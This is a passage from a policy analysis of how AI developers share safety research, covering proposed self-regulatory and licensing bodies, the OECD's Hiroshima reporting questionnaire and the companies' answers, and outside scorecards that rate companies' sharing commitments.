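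OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since gone further, at least in what they say. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that in September OpenAI's Chris Lehane said collective safety came ahead of obtaining an antitrust exemption, and compared the three companies' collaboration to cooperation between rivals in aviation. Kitson does not specify which findings the companies exchange, whether these include methods for reducing risk, or whether anyone else receives them.

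The recipients are therefore members in one case and three companies in the other. Outsiders cannot see who contributes and who mostly receives. A charter could require the body to publish how many findings each company had shared and how many of those the others had used, which would show this without exposing anything dangerous.

The private channel would need protection. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every leading model would become a major target for spies, and a store of unpublished safety findings would be one too. They propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. None of these is meant for other developers, so a duty to share research with them would need a fourth. The three also want companies to pay for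 common testing tools that every evaluator could use. This is closer to research sharing than most of the other plans, although a company could meet the request by paying, without sharing any research.

The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the main legal limit on private governance and recommends "carefully bounded information sharing". An exchange of safety research that also included prices or release dates would be hard to defend under antitrust law.

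### Approval before release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a public regulator. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. From the day it opened, a federal agency could block a model's release, without the voluntary period that Hassabis wants. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets as leverage.

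The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has a similar worry about starting with volunteers. In *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), he accepts the practical case for it but asks for a precise timetable for making the system compulsory.

The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Transformer reported in December that the regulator would sit in the Commerce Department and that stronger state laws would remain in force. The bill had not passed as of 4 December. Neither its approval requirement nor the power Amodei wants would require developers to share research. A developer could satisfy the regulator that its own model was safe and keep the method to itself.

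Schiff also has a bill with Senator Jim Banks that, according to Kitson, would give developers a limited antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Together with Schiff's other bill, which would create an official who could refuse a release, it contains most of what a sharing duty needs. Congress would still have to require developers to take part in the exchange as a condition of approval.

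A public agency would find it harder to run that exchange well. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. An agency without such people might accept a vague description of a safeguard because nobody there had tried to build it. It could borrow engineers from the companies, but then it would take on some of the problems of self-regulation.

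### Private power and the Constitution

American courts limit how far Congress can hand coercive power to private bodies. A private regulator may help run a public programme but must remain subordinate to officials. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency approve rules, hear appeals and have its own enforcement powers.

This loses some of the speed that made the idea attractive. In April, Thomas wanted minor rule changes to take effect at once, with the agency free to suspend them later. By July he had concluded that the agency must approve every new rule. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the general problem: loose supervision leaves public power in private hands, but tightening it brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

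The same analysis describes how this happened in finance, where a 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. After self-regulation fell short, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency then reviewed more rules and penalties and wrote more rules of its own. A federal appeals court has since found, at a preliminary stage of *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviews the case. An AI regulator might likewise be unable to expel a firm quickly on its own, even though expulsion is the sanction that makes a charter stronger than a fine.

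A drift towards state control may be good for research sharing, because members, unlike an agency, have commercial reasons to keep a sharing rule weak. The Cato analysis would in any case have a federal agency make decisions that compel disclosure, or review them before they take effect. A rule requiring developers to give unpublished methods to rivals would seem to be one such decision. The analysis also proposes splitting the regulator into specialist bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biological risks. That might produce better tests, but a safeguard that works against both kinds of misuse could then reach only one group of engineers.

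Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA is unlawful because its officials wield executive power without having been appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires. Closer supervision would not answer this objection. Thomas's design would be especially vulnerable to it, because he wants only the board to be able to remove its members, so that a president cannot control it. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, is pressing the argument in court, and a new AI body would take a risk by starting work before the courts settle the point. A licensing agency with properly appointed leaders would avoid the problem.

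Developers could also object that a sharing rule takes their trade secrets without payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property protected against such takings. But it rejected the claim for data that the company had submitted as a condition of registering a product, knowing the government might disclose it. That reasoning favours making sharing a condition of a licence over simply ordering developers to publish.

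### Capture by the largest members

FINRA has strong formal powers, but critics think it uses them too gently. Kahn quotes a former enforcement chief who thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought qualified, though SLCG advises on securities litigation and so has some interest in finding bad brokers.

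An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, all powerful. Thomas thinks the small number would make them easier to watch. He would also give independent governors a majority of two or three seats. But each new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors, so the industry could veto the people meant to restrain it.

A public majority on a board can also be temporary. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. In November 2026, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve an industry majority. The public-majority requirement dates from an SEC case against FINRA's predecessor. Congress could reduce this risk for an AI body by fixing the balance of the board in the statute.

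Funding can also give AI companies influence over the standards. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and they want no AI company money behind the standards. Thomas would fund the budget through a levy on computing providers, which would reduce any one developer's influence. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a replacement for public oversight. That seems right for sharing. The bodies' members know which findings are useful, but a public official should decide whether they have to share them.

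### Developers outside the exchange

Axios reports a fear that certification would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security teams to get through it. Thomas replies that the computing for a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would deter few serious entrants. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier.

These are reasonable answers on cost, but the exemption works against small developers when it covers research sharing. An exempt start-up would presumably also miss what the members shared, and it is probably less able to discover the same safeguards itself. The body could release findings to non-members once they were safe to publish, or admit smaller firms to the exchange without the full set of duties.

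Thomas would require foreign developers to follow the American rules but give them no vote or board seat, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. If a safeguard against misuse reached only American members, a comparable foreign model could remain open to the same misuse. Companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download, would answer to the supervising agency and take no part in the body.

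Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments. Google hopes that countries will recognise each other's test results, so that a model verified in one country could be sold in another. This would spare companies repeated tests, but a country can accept a passing result from abroad without learning how the developer achieved it.

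## What developers report under the Hiroshima Code

By the end of November 2026, 44 organizations had answered an OECD question about sharing research on AI risks. The question is part of the HAIP reporting framework, the voluntary questionnaire through which the G7 monitors the Hiroshima Code. The answers are public, so anyone can read what companies say about the Code's non-binding research-sharing clause.

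### How the questionnaire works

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions under seven themes: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, internal governance, marking AI-generated content, research, and benefits to society. Organizations answered nearly every question in their own words, at any length, and ticked a box to confirm that the answers were truthful. The OECD then published the reports on its website.

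The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participating organizations to report at least once a year. OECD staff check that each organization is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD may delist an organization that gave false information or acted differently from what it reported, but an employee or a journalist would probably have to discover the discrepancy.

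In a notice above its list of reports, the OECD also tells organizations not to include confidential or proprietary information. A developer can therefore use its report to point to research it has already cleared for release, but not to pass an unpublished method to other firms.

In the first version, the OECD asked about the research-sharing clause in a single question: "How does your organization share research and best practices on addressing or managing risk?" The wording closely follows the last sentence of Action 8, but the question appeared in the section on governance and incidents, whose heading lists five actions but not Action 8. The section that lists Action 8 is about doing research. There the OECD asked how organizations "advance research and investment" in areas such as security, fairness and interpretability (working out why a model produces the outputs it does). It also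 asked whether they take part in "projects, collaborations, and investments in research" on safety, and what they do about the marking of AI content and about social and environmental risks. The OECD did not ask in any of these four questions who receives the results.

The current form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 questions, many with several parts. It combines tick-boxes with free text and marks which questions suit companies that develop models, build applications or use AI systems.

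| Subject | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing research and best practices | How the organization does it | Whether it does (yes, no or not applicable), then how |
| Doing research | Four open questions | Boxes for areas of research and investment, then examples |
| Sharing evaluation results | How the organization does it | Boxes for the channels, then details and recipients |
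| Sharing reports of incidents and vulnerabilities | Two open questions | Who has access to the reporting channels, how information is shared, and what type |

The new sharing question, number 24, improves on the old one in one respect. A company can now answer "no", whereas the old wording assumed that every organization shared something. If it answers "yes", the OECD asks it to describe how it shares "research or good practices", and gives publications and conferences as examples. As under Action 8 itself, a company that only talks about its own procedures at a conference can truthfully answer "yes".

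Version 2.0 covers vulnerabilities more thoroughly. The OECD asks what type of information a company shares and which groups, such as industry partners, can use its reporting channels. It does not ask which research findings a company has released or who received them. The closest question is 28, on research and investment, where organizations "may also indicate" whether their outputs are public, limited to partners or undisclosed, but they don't have to.

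The OECD also changed the list of research areas. The first version named bias and fairness, while the second has "data quality and representativeness" and a box for anything else, so readers can no longer easily count how many organizations study harmful bias, one of the G7's research priorities.

Two other additions could spread useful material. Many questions now have a space for the tools and metrics an organization uses, linked to an OECD catalogue where it can add new ones. Engineers elsewhere can run any tool in the catalogue that is openly available, so these spaces may do more for shared research than question 24. The OECD also took a question from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, another voluntary text, about whether organizations publish statistics on how people use their AI. This question shows that the OECD can ask about a specific kind of published output when governments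 or companies have named one, although usage statistics aren't research on reducing risk.

The developer whose monitor cut the success rate of an attack from 6% to 0.3% could answer "yes" to question 24 and write that it publishes papers, speaks at conferences and belongs to an industry forum. All of this could be true even if none of its papers mentioned the monitor. OECD staff would accept the answer as complete, and other developers would still have to invent the monitor themselves. The OECD could learn more by asking for a list of the risk-mitigation findings the developer released in the past year, with dates and links.

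### Who files and who stays away

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a blog post from November 2026, counts 25 reports in 2025 and 31 more between June and September 2026. The OECD's list has no French organizations in 2025 but nine in the 2026 group, which reported while France held the G7 presidency. The nine include the Paris transport operator RATP and several small software firms. Japan had nine reports in 2025 and seven in the 2026 group.

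Among the leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed reports in both years. Meta, xAI and Nvidia, half of the companies that signed the White House accord, have never filed, and neither has any Chinese developer. In January 2026, researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two American research organizations, published a study of the first round, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). They found that the eligibility rules excluded organizations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia.

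Seventeen organizations sat on the task force that advised the OECD and helped design the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them had filed a report by late November 2025. Meta, the French developer Mistral AI and the Canadian software company OpenText were among those that had not. OpenText has since filed, but Meta and Mistral AI have not.

Public pledges have also been a poor guide to who would report. When it launched version 2.0 in May, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organizations that had pledged to complete the new form. By 30 November, only about 20 had done so. Mistral and Amazon were among those that had not, though Amazon had reported in 2025. More may still file, because the OECD first encouraged organizations to file by 1 September but now plans to analyse reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. Anthropic filed even though it was not on the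 list of pledges.

Nine of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025 had not filed again by the end of November 2026, although all nine had passed the 12-month limit. They include SoftBank and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks.

The workload alone is unlikely to explain why some large developers don't take part. The OECD estimates that completing the form takes three to four hours. Gathering the answers and getting lawyers to approve them will take longer, but the cost is still tiny next to that of training a model. Companies that stay away may see little benefit in taking part, or may not want to put more statements on record. Their absence does not show that their safety work is worse or that they share less research. Meta, for example, could release more useful tools than some companies that file, and this would not appear in the reports.

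### What the first reports contained

The OECD has generally read the reports favourably. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). The OECD (2025) announced their results that September and concluded that leading developers were taking "significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". It cited increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating and reducing risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand how models behave.

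The OECD's earlier blog post, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, gives more detail on the first 19 reports. All participants described several layers of risk management, such as technical safeguards, internal procedures and monitoring. Companies with consumer products often published documents about their models, while those selling to businesses tended to give such information privately to clients. On research, the post mentions internal safety laboratories, open-source tools and work with universities. Several participants contributed to bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum or to the OECD's catalogue of tools.

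Open-source tools are the most relevant item here because other developers can use them. The other items could describe a company that shares a great deal or almost nothing, since a firm can run a large safety laboratory without sharing its best results.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read all 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for civil society groups or major AI companies. They wanted to hear from people outside the companies that had filed, since earlier studies had mostly relied on participants. But they recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the AI field as a whole. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Awareness is probably lower among people who don't follow AI policy.

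The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. In their appendix, Bogen and colleagues list 10 pages for Anthropic, 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. Length is a poor measure of substance. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, filed 43 pages but marked several sections not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, filed 14 pages, four more than Anthropic.

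About a third of the organizations relied heavily on links to other documents, and about a third referred readers to their earlier answers. Thirteen described company-wide policies, ten combined these with material about particular models, and one focused mainly on its models. A customer comparing two developers might therefore find a general policy in one report and test procedures for a single model in the other.

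Most answers were general, even the longer ones. Organizations wrote that they had red teams and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most also did not clearly distinguish practices already in use from those they were planning or piloting. A sentence such as "we monitor deployed systems for misuse" might refer to a system that checks every conversation or to a trial covering one product. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked only whether an organization did something.

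For research sharing, the reports' lack of figures matters more than their brevity. An engineer deciding whether to copy a safeguard needs to know how often it fails and how much it slows the product down. A report without either figure only describes a practice, even if the company has excellent research.

The study also found that some developers of large general models gave less detail than their resources would have allowed. They pointed to safety frameworks and other documents written for their own websites. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may prefer to use their own publications to control what they disclose.

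Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. The authors say that donations did not influence their findings. Their criticism of the largest developers gives some reason to believe them, although their recommendations mostly aim to improve the voluntary scheme and don't call for a compulsory one.

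### One developer's answer on sharing

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) illustrates the reliance on links. In 32 of its 39 answers, the company did little more than send readers to other pages, mainly its online Transparency Hub. In one of these, on sharing research, Anthropic named two sections of the hub, one on sharing information about risks and threats and the other on public awareness, but no paper, tool or finding. All four answers on research and investment were also references to the hub.

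The company was a little more specific about incidents. It cited the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which it had signed, but did not say in its answer what it had shared under the agreement.

Anthropic regularly publishes safety research, so its answer in the HAIP report understates how much it shares. A company that wrote at length about its commitment to openness might seem to share more than it does. The reports are therefore a poor measure of how much companies share, though they are evidence of how companies describe their sharing.

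Bogen and colleagues want organizations to answer within the form, partly because linked pages can change or disappear. That is good advice for descriptions of policy. Anthropic wrote that it updates its hub with each model release, so someone following the links a year later may read about different models from the ones it meant. For research, however, a link can be better than an answer in the form, because a paper explaining how to build a safeguard would give other developers far more than a paragraph about the company's research culture. But Anthropic's references lead to general pages instead of particular findings.

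### What the OECD can count in the 2026 reports

The new tick-boxes let the OECD count answers more easily. The first detailed figures are about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, for example by using software tools. According to the OECD's 1 December 2026 post *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organizations build or deploy agents.

| Practice | Organizations reporting it, out of 26 |
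|---|---|
| Specific methods for identifying risks from agents | 20 |
| Coverage of agents in risk management over the system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessments that go beyond the model to its tools, data and surroundings | 8 |

These numbers help identify practices that are still uncommon. An agent with access to a company's payment system can do more damage than the same model in a chat window, yet only eight organizations described assessments that would account for such differences. Some of the other 18 may do this without having mentioned it.

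One of the eight, a firm with fewer than ten employees, assesses which connections and tools each AI system can reach and "what it could do without human action". Another small company could adopt this check straight away, so it is worth sharing even though it involves no experiment. It shows why the G7's request covered more than research papers.

A similar count for question 24 would be much less informative. Suppose 28 of the 31 organizations answered "yes". A developer that had released a tested safeguard would count the same as a consultancy that had given a talk on good governance. Someone could use the free-text answers to tell them apart, but would have to read all 28 and decide which activities led to something another developer could use.

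### Why companies took part, and why they resisted scores

Three Japanese academics asked participants about their reasons soon after the first reports came out. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participants, seven Japanese companies and four American ones, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could not interview the other eight, including Anthropic. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report, and they spoke on condition of anonymity. Sessions lasted about 30 to 45 minutes per company, and some included more than one company, which may have made people less frank.

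Companies reported for different reasons. Some wanted recognition from the G7 and the OECD, or hoped the format would eventually meet several countries' legal requirements, so that they would not have to write separate reports. Others wanted to influence domestic rules and show regulators that they were prepared. Companies that sell to businesses saw the report as a way to answer customers' questions about risk, and some companies wrote mainly for the public, shareholders or students looking for jobs. Many also valued the discussions that preparing the report started between their departments.

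Ema and colleagues sorted these motives by intended audience. Their categories include governments, clients, technical partners and employees, but not safety engineers at rival developers, who would benefit most from shared research. This helps explain why the reports contain so few findings, since a company writing for a regulator or a customer will naturally describe how carefully it manages its own systems.

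In June 2025, the researchers presented their results at a meeting in Tokyo attended by most of the interviewees, officials and other academics. They had drawn up a sample ranking and criteria for evaluating the reports. Some participants objected strongly, concerned that a simple ranking would ignore differences between industries and cultures and make companies less willing to take part. Some people at the meeting or in the interviews wanted a culture in which submitting a report earned credit in itself.

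Ema and colleagues then advised against simple scores, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people try to do well on it. If reports earned points for mentioning red teams, every company would mention one. The researchers proposed instead that each organization state its intended audience at the start, and that verification take account of each company's circumstances. They also suggested a shared glossary, a shorter questionnaire and an annual HAIP summit in Hiroshima.

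The participants' objection to scores has some force, because companies may stop reporting to a voluntary scheme that embarrasses them. But the objectors were the companies that would have been scored. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gains little reputation if readers can't tell its report from a weak one, and that companies may resist comparison for fear of exposing gaps. Without comparison, a developer that names ten findings gets the same credit for filing as one that names none.

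A reviewer could avoid much of the problem by recording only whether an answer gives a working link to at least one method, dataset or tool that outsiders can obtain. A company could pass this test with something trivial, but not with polished prose alone. The reviewer would not need anyone's consent, because the reports are public.

### Whether reporting improves practice

The OECD's case for the framework is partly that preparing a report helps the company itself. Participants told the OECD that the work helped with coordination, comparison with other organizations and deciding who is responsible for what. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also describes the process as a way to build internal capacity. This is plausible because, for example, a company has to find out who keeps its incident records before it can answer a question about them.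 If nobody does, the company can fix that before publishing its answer.

Companies also see commercial advantages. In a July 2026 OECD blog post, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce argues that conflicting national rules are a major obstacle to responsible AI and that companies need a common framework and language. Salesforce contributed to version 2.0, so it has some stake in the scheme's success. If large customers started asking suppliers for HAIP reports, companies would have a reason to write better ones. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments and large buyers consider the reports when they award contracts.

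The evidence that practice has improved is weak. It comes from organizations that chose to take part, and often from the employees who wrote the reports, who are likely to think the work was worthwhile. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had written their reports mostly by rearranging public information, which suggests that their companies changed little. Others had to collect new information, and several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate their departments. Reporting is most likely to have uncovered something in those cases, but neither Ema and colleagues nor Bogen and colleagues name a policy that a company changed as a result.

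In their survey, Bogen and colleagues asked people whose organizations had filed a report whether completing it had encouraged changes to internal policies. Respondents could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", but the published findings do not include a count of the answers.

A better test is now possible because 16 organizations filed in both 2025 and 2026. A researcher could look for practices that appear only in the later report and ask each company when it introduced them. The change of questionnaire makes this harder. If a company ticked the box for independent red teaming in 2026 but hadn't mentioned it in 2025, it might have hired testers since then, or it might already have had them and reported them only because of the new box. Bogen and colleagues suggested encouraging companies to explain how their governance had changed over time, but version 2.0 has no question about changes since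 the previous report. The researcher would also need to look at companies that never filed, since new laws and customer demands could have led all companies to make similar changes.

Reporting could also be useful without any one company improving. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* repeats a conclusion from the 2025 analysis, that voluntary disclosures can together give policymakers evidence. The figures on agents support this to some extent, because a regulator could use them to see which precautions are already common enough to require. State legislators in America based their disclosure laws largely on existing industry practice, and the HAIP reports make such practice easier to find. But the reports contain much more about risk management than about research sharing, so a legislator who relied on them would probably write another duty to describe practices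 rather than a duty to share research.

Question 24 could still influence sharing, since some companies may start sharing to avoid publicly answering "no" under their own names. However, the easiest way for a company to change its answer to "yes" is to give a conference talk about its own procedures.

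## Scored comparisons of promises and conduct

Companies wrote the HAIP reports themselves, and the OECD did not check whether the answers were true. Outside researchers list what companies promised, or what a careful developer would do, and score each company on the public evidence.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the second commitment, the companies promised to "work toward" sharing information on risks with each other and with governments. The G7 made a similar request in Action 4 of its Hiroshima Code in October 2023. In the seventh commitment, which covers research on the risks AI poses to society, the companies promised to advance safety research but did not promise to share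 the results.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scores all 16 companies on what they themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item independently, agreed on about 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

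Five of the 30 items concern sharing or safety research.

| Item | Companies that got the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for developing shared standards and best practices | 16 |
| Advances AI safety research | 12 |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that exchanges information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

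The four sharing items average 53%, the same as the commitments as a whole, though scores vary widely. Every company had joined something, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for giving a government body non-public information.

### How a membership became a score

Amazon scored three out of four points on sharing. It got one for joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group to which all 16 companies belonged. It got two more for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, which counted both as sharing information with companies and as joining a forum that exchanges information on risks. It missed the fourth because the scorers found no evidence that it shared information with government.

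Amazon therefore got 75% for joining two bodies, whether or not it had given the other members any findings. The Forum announced its members' information-sharing agreement only in March 2025, three months after the cut-off.

The research item has a similar problem. Amazon got the point because it had developed and shared tools for building safeguards and testing models. Anthropic got it for a page describing its research directions. Anthropic has published a great deal of safety research, but of the evidence cited for the two companies, only Amazon's was something another developer could use. Adobe did not get the point because Wang and colleagues did not count its work on fairness as safety research, although the White House had named harmful bias in the same commitment. Adobe would have a better case under Action 8 of the Hiroshima Code.

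The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself earned two of the 30 points, or about 7 percentage points, so it explains at most a fifth of the gap. The companies that signed first also scored higher than those that signed in September 2023 (69% versus 45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already working in ways that fitted the commitments. This selection problem affects any comparison of volunteers, and nobody had scored these companies before they signed.

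In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories how they had met each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found more evidence of technical work, such as red-teaming, and investment in safety research than of information sharing. Meta has argued that it met the sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they gave credit only for sharing information beyond what was public. This is a fair reading of a promise to share with companies and governments, but it would also mean that a developer that published all its safety methods would get no points for sharing.

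The scores also contain at least one error. The paper lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights, but a table of results gives it full marks. The industry average for that commitment is 17% with the zero and 23% with full marks, and the paper gives both figures.

### Promises in safety frameworks

Other researchers have compared companies' documents with what regulators or risk experts expect. For *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (July 2025) searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages matching the measures in the safety and security section of the European Code's third draft. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. They did not score the companies or judge their legal compliance.

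This finding supports the view that the European drafters mostly wrote down what several companies already claimed to do. It is weaker evidence about sharing and reporting, because most measures can have precedents even if the measures on sharing have few, and a relevant passage may be much less demanding than the measure it matches. For example, a company's statement that it "engages with industry partners" is relevant to sharing but doesn't commit the company to share anything.

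SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could have raised their scores considerably by adopting provisions from each other's frameworks.

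One criterion covers sharing information with peers and government. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% because they specified both what they would share and with whom. Anthropic promised, for example, to tell AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum about worrying capabilities related to biological and other weapons. Amazon scored 75%. Half of the 12 companies scored 25% or less, often because they wrote only that they "may" share something. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's high score with some caution.

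Amazon's promise is the closest of the three to the research-sharing clause, because Amazon committed to using the Forum to share threat patterns "as well as responses and mitigation". Anthropic's promise mainly covers dangers rather than fixes. Companies score higher on the criterion when they are precise about what they will share, whether or not the information would help another developer fix its model.

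### The two main indexes

Two groups score developers repeatedly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, on 100 items covering how a developer builds its flagship model, what the model can do, and how people use it. None of these areas covers findings meant for other developers.

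Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40 points, down from 58 in May 2024. The two editions are hard to compare because the 2025 index changed some items, made others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI.

The scores also depend on whether a company cooperates, because a company that takes part can look through its files for anything it is willing to release. In the 2024 round, developers released information on an average of 16.6 items that they had never made public, which is more than a quarter of the average score. These disclosures are probably the best evidence that scoring can change what companies publish, even when no law requires them to. For 2025, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted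 their own reports. The index's team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes the other index, the *AI Safety Index*, about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

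None of the ten indicators in the index's Information Sharing domain concerns safety research. One records whether a company has submitted a HAIP report and another whether it has signed the European Code. Others cover published system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), incident reporting, and positions on AI policy. A company can also gain credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, although the endorsement gives other developers no information about safety.

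Published safety research counts in a different domain, Existential Safety, where one indicator tracks research on extreme risks and another tracks support for outside researchers. The experts gave each company one grade for the whole domain, which also covers long-term strategy and the monitoring of models inside the company, so readers can't tell from the grades which company shares the most research. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. Because the research indicator focuses on extreme risks, it also leaves out much of the work on bias.

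A third group has looked directly at one kind of research sharing. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), by two researchers at Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 providers. It found uneven progress on the four practices listed in AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). One is to enable and share research on how models affect society after release. Such research shows more about where harm occurs, for example among teenagers who confide in chatbots, than about how to reduce it.

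### What the scores leave out

The same company can do very well or very badly on "information sharing", depending on who is scoring.

| Company | White House commitment on sharing, end of 2024 | Promises to share in its framework, 2025 | Information Sharing grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 90% | B+ |
| OpenAI | 100% | 10% | B– |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 75% | 50% | B– |
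| Amazon | 75% | 75% | Not graded |

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks because it belonged to the Forum and let the US AI Safety Institute test its models. SaferAI gave it 10% because OpenAI's framework did not specify what it would share. Both scores are reasonable, but neither measures how many useful findings OpenAI has given other developers.

Counting research can change how companies rank. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower focus, since broader assessments also give credit for safety research and reports on individual models. The narrower focus prevents large companies from gaining points simply by publishing more, but it also means that a company's research output has no effect on its score.

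Missing evidence is harder to score. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they could not find enough public evidence, although the companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. xAI had answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but did not in July, and its overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 out of 4.3. The fall may reflect missing answers, worse practice, or both.

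Outside scorers are especially likely to miss research sharing because some of the most valuable exchanges should stay private. Suppose a developer gives three rivals a way to block a new attack and asks them to keep it quiet until everyone has fixed their models. The developer has done what the G7 asked, but an outside scorer would see nothing. Binding rules may increase what outsiders miss. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, as the European Code does by directing full Model Reports to the AI Office.

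Differences in what companies make also affect their scores. In the White House study, a company that produced no audio or images automatically got all four points for marking AI-generated content. If such a company had 11 points out of 30, removing those four items would lower its score from 37% to 27%. Other items penalized companies for which they made little sense. For example, companies that mostly do not build models lost points for not describing how they protect model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to a company's role.

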